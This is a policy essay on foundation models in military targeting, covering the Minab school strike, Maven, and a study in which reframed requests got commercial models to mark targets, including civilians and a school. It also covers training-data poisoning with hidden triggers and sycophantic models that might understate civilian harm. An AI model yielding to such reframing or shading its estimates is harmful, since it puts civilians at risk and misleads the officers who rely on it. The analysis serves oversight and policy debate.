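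An attacker can sabotage a model through data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages separately. If the owner of a domain on the list lets it lapse, an attacker can buy it and change what developers download. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2024) described this method, and Khlaaf and colleagues rely on that paper. The planted behaviour can stay hidden until a particular cue appears. A poisoned image model might recognise every tank except those with a certain painted mark. A worker who rates a model's outputs for training could cause similar damage by deliberately giving bad ratings.

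All of this comes from laboratory demonstrations, and Khlaaf and colleagues cite no poisoning attack on a military system in use. This is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor is hard to notice and an army that found one probably wouldn't announce it. Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, warned in 2023 that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were not recommended for operational use, but the Pentagon has since adopted them widely.

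The more persuasive worry is that an enemy could learn to attack an army's software without the help of a saboteur. An enemy normally can't practise on this software because the army keeps it secret. But if it is a fine-tuned version of a commercial model, the enemy can subscribe to the original and look for weaknesses at leisure. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which inputs that defeated one model also defeated others, so an attack developed on the public version might well work on the military one.

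A separate military model may not solve the problem. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that it would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract data from its answers. To match a commercial model's general abilities, it would also need an enormous amount of text, most of which would have to come from the web and would carry the same risk of poisoning. A smaller, carefully documented dataset would be traceable but would produce a narrower model. This may be why they recommend that governments assess whether military-only models are feasible, instead of simply telling them to build some.

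The premise supports separation much more strongly for some tasks than for others. A hidden flaw in a model that drafts purchasing paperwork would do little harm, and a clerk would probably catch it. The same flaw in a model that nominates targets could kill people before anyone looked for it. An army could reasonably keep commercial models for office work and require narrow, traceable software for targeting.

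### What later progress has overtaken

Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that deep neural networks, the technology behind foundation models, "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". That view was common in 2024 but now looks wrong. Anthropic has since announced that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but Claude had no complete computer-checkable version to copy. The claim can be defended by stretching "data distribution" to cover whatever a model turns out to do, but then it no longer predicts where models will fail.

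General models don't always need special training to be useful in military work. Without a search tool, Claude Mythos Preview located social media photos with a median error of 37 km. The top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, had a median error of 151 km, though the comparison is rough because they saw different images.

In Anthropic's drone tests, no model could consistently write software that hit a vehicle when it was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. All of them did poorly when false satellite signals slowly pulled the drone off course. These were simulations with a fixed number of attempts, and a team of engineers with real drones would get further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still said in 2026 that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous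 weapons*.

Progress of this kind weakens the charge that foundation models are unfit for military work, but adds to the fear of what an adversary could do with one. It does not reduce the traceability problem, because a more capable model is no easier to trace.

### The Vals AI study

Khlaaf and colleagues also claimed that users could bypass any guardrail a developer adds. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI tested how well guardrails stop commercial models from finding targets when asked. Its report, *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, covers 14 models, which came from eight developers according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

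The researchers set three tasks:

- **Drone images.** They built a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists and medics, and took pictures from almost 200 camera positions. The model had to draw a box around each military target.
- **A reconnaissance flight.** The model reported whether it could see people below. A simulated strike followed each time it said yes, and the model then saw a picture of the result.
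- **Satellite images.** The model marked and ranked targets in real pictures of Minab, the Iranian city where a US strike hit a school beside a military complex in February 2026.

About half the models identified targets as soon as the researchers asked, and almost all did so after the researchers reframed the request as something harmless, according to Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*. The split was not a clean one, because every model marked targets at least some of the time. Results for three models on the drone images, as given in Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) and by Wilkins (2026), in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, show how much they differed:

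| Model | Responses that marked at least one target | The same, after reframing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |

The reframing hardly mattered for Opus 5.5, which mostly complied anyway. It removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's resistance.

In the reconnaissance task, most models carried on after seeing the dead and wounded. *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов* (Antipov, 2026) describes one run in which Opus 5.5 stopped only after its reports had led to eight strikes. The victims included children and a soldier trying to surrender.

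Vals AI also found that none of its requests were blocked by a classifier, a separate program that screens requests to a model. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced new classifiers against weapons development. Drawing boxes around people in a picture may not have counted as weapons development, which would be a serious gap because a targeting system needs those boxes.

The study supports much of what Khlaaf and colleagues feared about proliferation. A person with an ordinary account, no military contract and no special skill could get leading models to pick out targets. Vals AI is most concerned about non-state armed groups using models this way.

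EconoTimes reports that general-purpose models respond too slowly for live targeting and need more computing power than a drone can carry. The researchers worry more that models could help prepare training data. Training a small program to recognise soldiers requires thousands of labelled images. A commercial model could label them in place of people working by hand, and the small program could then run on the drone, far below any compute threshold. But people already label images for low wages, and Vals AI did not compare a group using a foundation model with one that hired labellers, so the study shows that the help is available but not how much uplift it gives.

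The study provides much less evidence about accuracy in war. The percentages in the table count any marked target, as Antipov notes, and the battlefield was full of real soldiers and armoured vehicles, so a model that correctly marked only a tank would still raise its score. GPT-6 Astra's 6% likewise reflects how often it went along with the request, not how well it can tell a medic from a rifleman. Vals AI does report that models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers.

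The Minab images come closest to testing accuracy, because the school was known to be a wrong answer. A fence had separated it from the military complex for years, and the sharper images showed children in a playground. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials (69%), compared with 6% for the older Opus 4.6. Three OpenAI models never marked it at first, but after the reframing they did so in 28% to 41% of trials, according to EconoTimes. If they had left it unmarked because they recognised a school, the reframing should have made little difference. More likely, they had been refusing the task, or the reframing changed what they treated as a target.

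The researchers also tested only one site, Minab, and chose it because a real strike had gone wrong there, so the result can't be used to estimate an error rate for targeting in general. 24 Канал's *Это доступно каждому* (2026) points out that they tested commercial models, not the versions that companies supply to armed forces. A military version may refuse less and have better intelligence to work from, and an analyst is supposed to check what it marks. To estimate how often such a system errs in war, researchers would need many sites whose true use they knew, the software that armies run, and a comparison with analysts working without it.

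## How foundation models shape decisions to use force

In publicly reported cases, militaries have mostly used foundation models for targeting in decision-support systems, where a person formally approves each strike, rather than in autonomous weapons, which need no such approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, has said that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf called the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice", because an officer under time pressure may approve whatever the software recommends.

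Software can shape a decision to kill even when a person makes it, as it did in a 2019 strike in Syria. While US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, image-recognition software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, a decision he might never have faced without the software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two people, and that a survivor said all three were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

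Newer systems do more than identify objects. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes an analyst who asks a system for targets. The system combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. When one target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm.

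The officers in this example make a real choice between letting the target escape and putting more civilians at risk. They may also be better informed than they would be without the system, since a rushed staff might have no estimate of civilian harm. But the software produced both the options and the estimate, and if it left out a safer option, the officers may never think of it.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should ask how much control people keep, instead of whether a human is "in the loop". One way to judge this is to ask whether the person who approved a strike had enough time and information to decide differently.

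### The kill chain, stage by stage

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is an interactive feature published in July 2026 that follows a fictional strike through six stages. Airwars, which investigates civilian harm in war, made it with the AI Now Institute. In the story, an army is watching a town in a neighbouring country from which enemy forces have launched attacks.

| Stage | What happens | Who or what does the work |
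|---|---|---|
| Sensors and data | Software scans satellite images and flags twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go | Computer vision |
| Surveillance | A phone enters the area and sends a text message, which the system intercepts and translates | A phone-tracking system and a language model |
| Intelligence and identification | The system matches the phone to a man called Christo and rates him 7 out of 10 for likely membership of the enemy army; an analyst confirms the rating | Databases, a risk-scoring model, language models and computer vision, then a person |
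| Selection | A drone's software identifies trucks, crates and "military-aged males"; the analyst infers that the crates hold weapons | Computer vision, then a person |
| Strike | A drone attacks, possibly with the help of a neural network | A person who approves the strike, then guidance software |
| Assessment | The army estimates the damage | Analysts with AI tools |

The language model's translation sets off everything that follows, even though translating seems like a minor job. The translated text contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure. The analyst can see the original message but can't read the dialect, and the translator on duty is unavailable. Because the threat now counts as imminent, the analyst has only three minutes to review the evidence against Christo. A mistranslation would therefore create the suspicion and leave little time to check it.

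Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models on intercepted Arabic. In one case, a model confused a word for "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list, though someone caught the mistake.

The evidence in Christo's file is weaker than it looks. About 20% of his Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections are in the enemy army. He has phoned its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have tracked him near one of its bases three times. But having a brother in that army could innocently explain all of these connections. A scoring model that treats them as separate pieces of evidence would count that one fact several times. The analyst runs out of time, skips the rest of the file and confirms the score.

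Airwars invented the story because real military systems are classified. It can show how an error might pass from one stage to the next, but not how often that happens. Some evidence suggests that people have a limited part in real operations too. Antipov cites a recent book on US military AI, which found that in some operations people took part directly in only two of six stages and partly supervised one more, while the other three were automatic. He also reports that jamming can degrade the software that guides a drone during the strike.

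Faster data processing has military value. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*, Ukraine has invested heavily in weapons and in AI for collecting and processing data, to make every stage of the kill chain more effective.

### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 as a pilot with Google, Palantir and other companies. It was meant to use computer vision to identify people and objects in drone and satellite footage, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Shabibi, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, writes that the software was in use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017. Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over much of the work.

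Maven later expanded beyond video to sources including phone locations, social media analysis, radar and infrared sensors (Toh and Ayoub, 2026, *The Business of Military AI*). Palantir's Maven Smart System brings these together on one screen and adds tools to analyse them. The Pentagon plans to raise spending on the system to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the original 2024 budget.

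Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems". With Maven they can identify a target, choose a way to attack it and send the order from a single program. Klare (2026) adds in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can identify the unit best placed to strike and suggest munitions.

In an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, 20 soldiers using Maven handled as much targeting work as 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The military then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour for the whole group, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 soldiers shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, less than half the time the analyst has in the Airwars story. However, many tactical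 decisions are less serious than approving a strike.

Maven did much of this before it included a foundation model. After Claude became part of the system in late 2024, commanders could ask for lists of particular kinds of target, such as radar stations or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. Klare writes that after a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. If that is right, Claude contributed to both selecting targets and assessing strikes.

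The White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral quoted in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. That would be more than 500 strikes a day, or more than 19,000 over the 38 days. Montgomery may have been describing an especially busy period.

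Neither figure shows how much Claude influenced the strikes. A model that sorts a list analysts have already compiled has much less influence than one that proposes the targets itself. Public accounts don't establish which was typical, or how often officers rejected a recommendation. The military itself may lack some of this information. According to an article from Newcastle University (2026), officials say they cannot tell whether AI played a part in particular strikes.

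Anthropic could not see how the military was using its model. One company official worried most that Anthropic had not validated Claude for compiling target lists, according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*. Company officials learned only afterwards that the military had used Claude to plan the January raid on Venezuela. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude with other companies' models, but they could well have the same problem. A former senior military official guessed that an AI company might have one or two people on site to help users, if any.

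### Office work on GenAI.mil

Far more people in the US military have access to foundation models for office work. The Pentagon built its GenAI.mil portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). These versions are allowed to handle sensitive data but not classified data. The Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms.

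Intelligence analysts also do office work, and a report that one of them writes with a chatbot can set off a military operation. In the spring of 2026, US military intelligence received a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's account as relayed in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo. US forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, and officials found the error only shortly before the operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

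*US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a description of the report as "entirely false". The claim that it almost started a war is harder to assess, since China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The incident is still clear evidence that a chatbot's error can bring a military close to using force, even when no targeting system is involved. It is also evidence that people can catch such errors, though here they did so late.

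### How models and their users go wrong

Fabricated output, as in the case of the Chinese ship, is the best-known fault of language models. Stale data can be just as dangerous, and a more capable model does not necessarily fix it. If a database still lists a building as a barracks years after the army moved out, even a model that reasons perfectly will recommend the wrong target. Out-of-date maps are one reported explanation for the strike on the school in Minab, although the role of AI there remains unclear. An enemy can also corrupt the data, for example by feeding false signals to a sensor.

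A reviewer should catch some of these errors, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes that less likely. It can affect users of reliable systems as well as unreliable ones. If a program is right 99 times out of 100, most checks will find nothing wrong, and a busy officer will be tempted to skip them.

Defense One describes experiments at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers. They sometimes relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". It is uncertain how well these findings apply to trained targeting officers, who have more reason to be careful than volunteers in an experiment but may have less time.

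Loss of skill takes longer to appear. An officer who has never put together a target file by hand will find it harder to notice when something is missing from one. Pierre Vandier, the French admiral who leads NATO's work on transformation, has said that users must remain able to criticise what an AI system shows them. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to preserve its users' skills or monitoring how the tools affected them. The military would also need these skills if it had to give up a model at short notice, as it may after a dispute with the supplier.

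Language models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which is known as sycophancy. In a Princeton study, a popular chatbot's ordinary replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that a military system might understate civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. The risk probably grows as a war goes on. The former official who spoke to Defense One said that after about two weeks an armed force is working through its prepared list of targets and starts demanding new ones. A sycophantic system could meet that demand by proposing weaker targets. Human staff officers feel the same pressure, but a commander can ask them who supplied a piece of intelligence and whether they trust it.

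Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list hidden tampering and models that pursue goals their operators did not intend. They claim only that the technical faults, which researchers have observed in experiments, could plausibly affect military systems.

### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves out decision support

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets a person has selected. It does not cover decision-support systems, because they don't fire anything. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say such systems have escaped scrutiny because policymakers presume they preserve human judgement.

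Suppose a program picks coordinates, an officer approves them after ten seconds, and a cruise missile flies to them. The directive has rules for the missile but none for the program, even though the program had more to do with who died. The laws of war still apply to the officer, but they don't specify how long a review should last or how accurate the software must be.

The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, almost two years before Claude became part of Maven. That version still appears to be in force. Tan (July 2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed an update.

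Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. Their proposals include:

- naming one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations;
- having people carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage;
- keeping readable records of the system's reasoning;
- reviewing the legality of the system itself, as armed forces already do for new weapons.

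Naming an accountable person would cost little, but it wouldn't give that person more time to review each target. Careful review of every target would probably prevent more mistakes, but it would be expensive because the number of reviewers would have to grow with the number of targets. An army that bought the software to target faster with fewer people may not want to hire them.

### An invented example of review time

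Commanders say AI is meant to speed up the kill chain, not to control it (Schogol, 2026, *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*). But speed can weaken human control even if nobody intends it to. The figures below are invented to show how.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and 3% of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. The number that pass is

1,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 12.

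The system then starts to propose 2,000 targets a day. The staff stays the same, so the time for each review halves, and the reviewers now catch only 40% of the errors:

2,000 × 0.03 × 0.60 = 36.

The number of targets has doubled, but the number of errors that pass review has tripled, from 12 to 36. Hiring enough reviewers to restore the original catch rate would reduce that to 24, still twice the original number. Some of the wrong targets will be empty buildings, so not every error will kill civilians. The army would also have nearly twice as many correct targets, which a commander might consider worth the extra mistakes.

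A supporter of military AI could reply that better models will make fewer errors. That is plausible, given how fast the models are improving. To get back to 12 a day at the higher volume, the error rate *e* would have to satisfy

2,000 × *e* × 0.60 = 12, so *e* = 0.01.

It would have to fall by two thirds, from 3% to 1%. If the army only wanted to keep wrong targets that pass at their original *share* of proposed targets, 1.2%, a fall to 2% would be enough.

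Automation bias could mean that the better model has to be even more accurate. If reviewers trusted it more and caught only 20% of its errors, its error rate would have to fall to 0.75%. If they approved everything, the rate would have to fall to 0.6%. This also supports the supporter's case, because a system with a 0.6% error rate would let through no more errors at 2,000 targets a day without review than the original system did at 1,000 with careful review.

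The real error rate could also be much higher than 3%. Khlaaf has put the baseline accuracy and reliability of these systems at 30% to 60%. If 40% of 1,000 targets proposed each day were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of those, 160 wrong targets would pass review daily. She gave no source for the range in the interview, though, and the accuracy of one algorithm is different from the accuracy of a target list that draws on several sources.

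Extra review time helps only if the reviewers have a way to discover the error. Suppose 60 of a day's 2,000 targets are wrong, 20 of them because of an outdated map, and the reviewers check the targets against the same map. Those 20 would pass even if the reviewers had unlimited time and caught all the other errors. To catch them, the reviewers would need a recent photograph or someone who knew the town.

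## Whether AI targeting has increased civilian deaths

The military-use argument depends heavily on the claim that AI already does grave harm to civilians. Testing this claim on a particular strike requires knowing which system the military used, whether it contained a foundation model, and whether the victims would have survived without it. The most important case is the strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war. It killed about 150 people, possibly more, and a foundation model may have been involved.

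### How the school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

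US intelligence databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

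On the morning of 28 February 2026, during the school week, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school twice. The first hit the lower storey, and the second hit the storey above after children had gone upstairs, according to a United Nations (UN) fact-finding mission's report quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Within two weeks, a preliminary US inquiry had found that officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

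The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime. A criminal court would require a higher standard of proof. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) identifies the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission also concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a missile that was aimed at the naval base next door and missed. However, the planners may not have known that the building was a school. They could have targeted it because their records still listed it as a military building.

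Published death tolls differ. Iranian state media gave the highest of those below, as reported by KEYT, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) relied on US officials. Two accounts of the UN mission's own count also disagree slightly, as a comparison of YAC News with EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) shows:

| Origin of the figure | Deaths | Children among them |
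|---|---|---|
| UN mission, according to YAC News | at least 156 | most |
| UN mission, according to EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |
| A separate UN communication in July, according to EconoTimes | at least 168 | no figure |
| US inquiry, according to The Intercept | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, according to KEYT | 182 | 168 |

The number 168 appears once as a count of all the dead and once as a count of the children, so somebody may have confused the two.

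The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and an official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections of 3 November.

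### What Maven and Claude did at Minab

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Former military officials said the naval compound had probably been on a Central Command list compiled over decades. They also said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, rather than known, fixed sites like this one.

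In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. It said that the Maven Smart System had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the investigation, reports that some of these staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists heavy reliance on AI as one failure in a chain that also included the wrong classification of the site and compressed timelines.

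The March and September accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. Both trace the error to a record that people failed to update, and Maven may have recommended the site because it was already on the old list. They differ on whether staff would have caught the mistake if they had trusted the software less. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on this, since they took part in the review and spoke six months later, while Albergotti's mostly described how the military normally chooses targets. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and officials who share the blame have a reason to shift some of it to the software. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

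Staffing cuts also removed people who might have noticed the school. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of these specialists assessed the Minab site. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At five minutes per target, checking them all would have taken one person about 83 hours, or a team of ten just over eight hours.

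Whether the children would have died without Maven depends on what the military would have done instead. If it had attacked the same 1,000 targets from the same database, they would probably have died anyway. If planners working by hand could have prepared only 300 targets for the first day, they might have left out a minor naval compound or had time to look at a recent photograph. The database record alone was therefore enough to cause the strike, but AI may have made it more likely by speeding up the work and giving staff false confidence.

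Public evidence does not establish what Claude did. Albergotti writes that it supplied Maven with quick summaries of relevant documents, a smaller job than proposing targets. The Decoder describes Claude as embedded in a system that suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude could have summarised a file on the compound, ranked the compound as a target, or had nothing to do with it. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what Claude had done. He also said the use did not break Anthropic's policies, because a person makes the final decision.

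Some public records make the evidence look firmer than it is. The AI Incident Database lists Maven and Claude only as "alleged" systems in the strike. But *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-generated entry on the OECD's incident monitor, states as fact that Maven's recommendations contributed to the strike. The entry is from March, six months before Bloomberg's investigation. Counts of such entries are not a reliable measure of the harm from military AI, because the entries are guesses.

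### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In an earlier case, the US military accepted that it had killed a civilian but could not say whether AI had helped choose the target. On 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away.

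That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian in the strikes and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) connected the two admissions and asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

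Those answers are hard to reconcile. Investigators who could not tell whether AI was involved would also find no indication of it. The system was almost certainly not a foundation model, because Moore spoke of computer vision and Claude became part of Maven only later that year.

Even a complete record might not show that AI caused this death. If the car was a legitimate target, the software identified it correctly, and al-Rawi died because someone fired while he was standing next to it. If the car was the wrong target, Maven's part in choosing it would matter a great deal. Al-Rawi's family has received no explanation or compensation.

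### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

A single case can't show whether AI has changed the overall number of deaths, so Airwars compared two periods of the US campaign in Somalia. Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. Shabibi took the strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces in the two years before that date and the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, from which the last row follows:

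| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths came from a rise in the number of deaths per strike.

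The higher toll per strike is weak evidence that targeting got worse, because one bad strike can kill 19 people. The share of strikes that harmed civilians is less affected by a single disaster. It also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 31 in 153, but a difference of about that size would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The rise in strikes is too large to be chance, and finding more targets was one of Maven's aims. But President Trump changed the rules in the same year. He designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have produced more strikes and more deaths without any AI. A stronger study would compare Somalia with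 a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was not used.

The data have other limits. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the "after" group includes an unknown number of strikes that did not. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that much of the information from before 2019 came from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. That switch fell in the middle of the "after" period, and a change in how researchers collect reports can change the count.

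Official figures would be even less useful. According to The Intercept (2020), the US command for Africa maintained in early 2020 that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child in April 2018. By that count, the toll was zero before Maven and two after it, far too few to analyse.

Shabibi's main conclusion is that nothing in the Somali data shows that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a cautious conclusion, and the evidence supports it. The headline on The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is also true, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise. The software was early computer vision and, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project, was less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain. We can learn little from a study of it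 about how a foundation model would perform in the same job.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is a much larger precedent. Gospel, a machine-learning platform, proposes targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender identifies people, and at one stage had marked 37,000 as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source told reporters of spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks.

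The Israeli military disputes this. In April 2024 it denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its rules require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful. The military could have such a rule even if the checks took only 20 seconds in practice, so its statement does not refute the source's account. However, one source's description does not establish how most officers worked.

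Commanders also decided how many of the listed people to attack, where to attack them and how many bystanders' deaths to accept. A shorter list made by hand might have led to fewer strikes, or to the same number of strikes on worse evidence. Gaza is still the best evidence for the fear that software can supply targets faster than people can judge them.

Khlaaf and colleagues cite such systems to show what targeting software does in war. Neither is a foundation model, which hardly matters for that purpose but matters more for policy, because an army that could not buy a commercial foundation model could still build a system like Lavender.

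### The case that AI can save civilians

Supporters of military AI can point to the same school in Minab. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the mistake, because a web search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A program could compare 1,000 targets with public maps and old photographs in minutes, which no staff could do by hand.

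The argument is strongest when AI checks a target that people have already chosen. A false alarm then only takes up some of an analyst's time, while wrongly identifying a target can kill people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software could flag those assumptions, but Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

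Since Minab, Palantir has added a check of this kind to Maven. It re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan fairly treats the update as proof that the earlier version had a gap, but it is also the improvement that supporters of AI have in mind. Without figures for how many wrong targets the check catches and how many valid ones it flags by mistake, outsiders cannot tell how well it works. They also cannot tell how much Central Command relies on it.

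Tests so far have had mixed results. Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. Those figures are old for this field. In the newer Vals AI study, Claude Opus 5.5 usually marked the Minab school as a target, but the researchers had asked it to find targets. A model with web access that was told to look for reasons not to strike might well do better.

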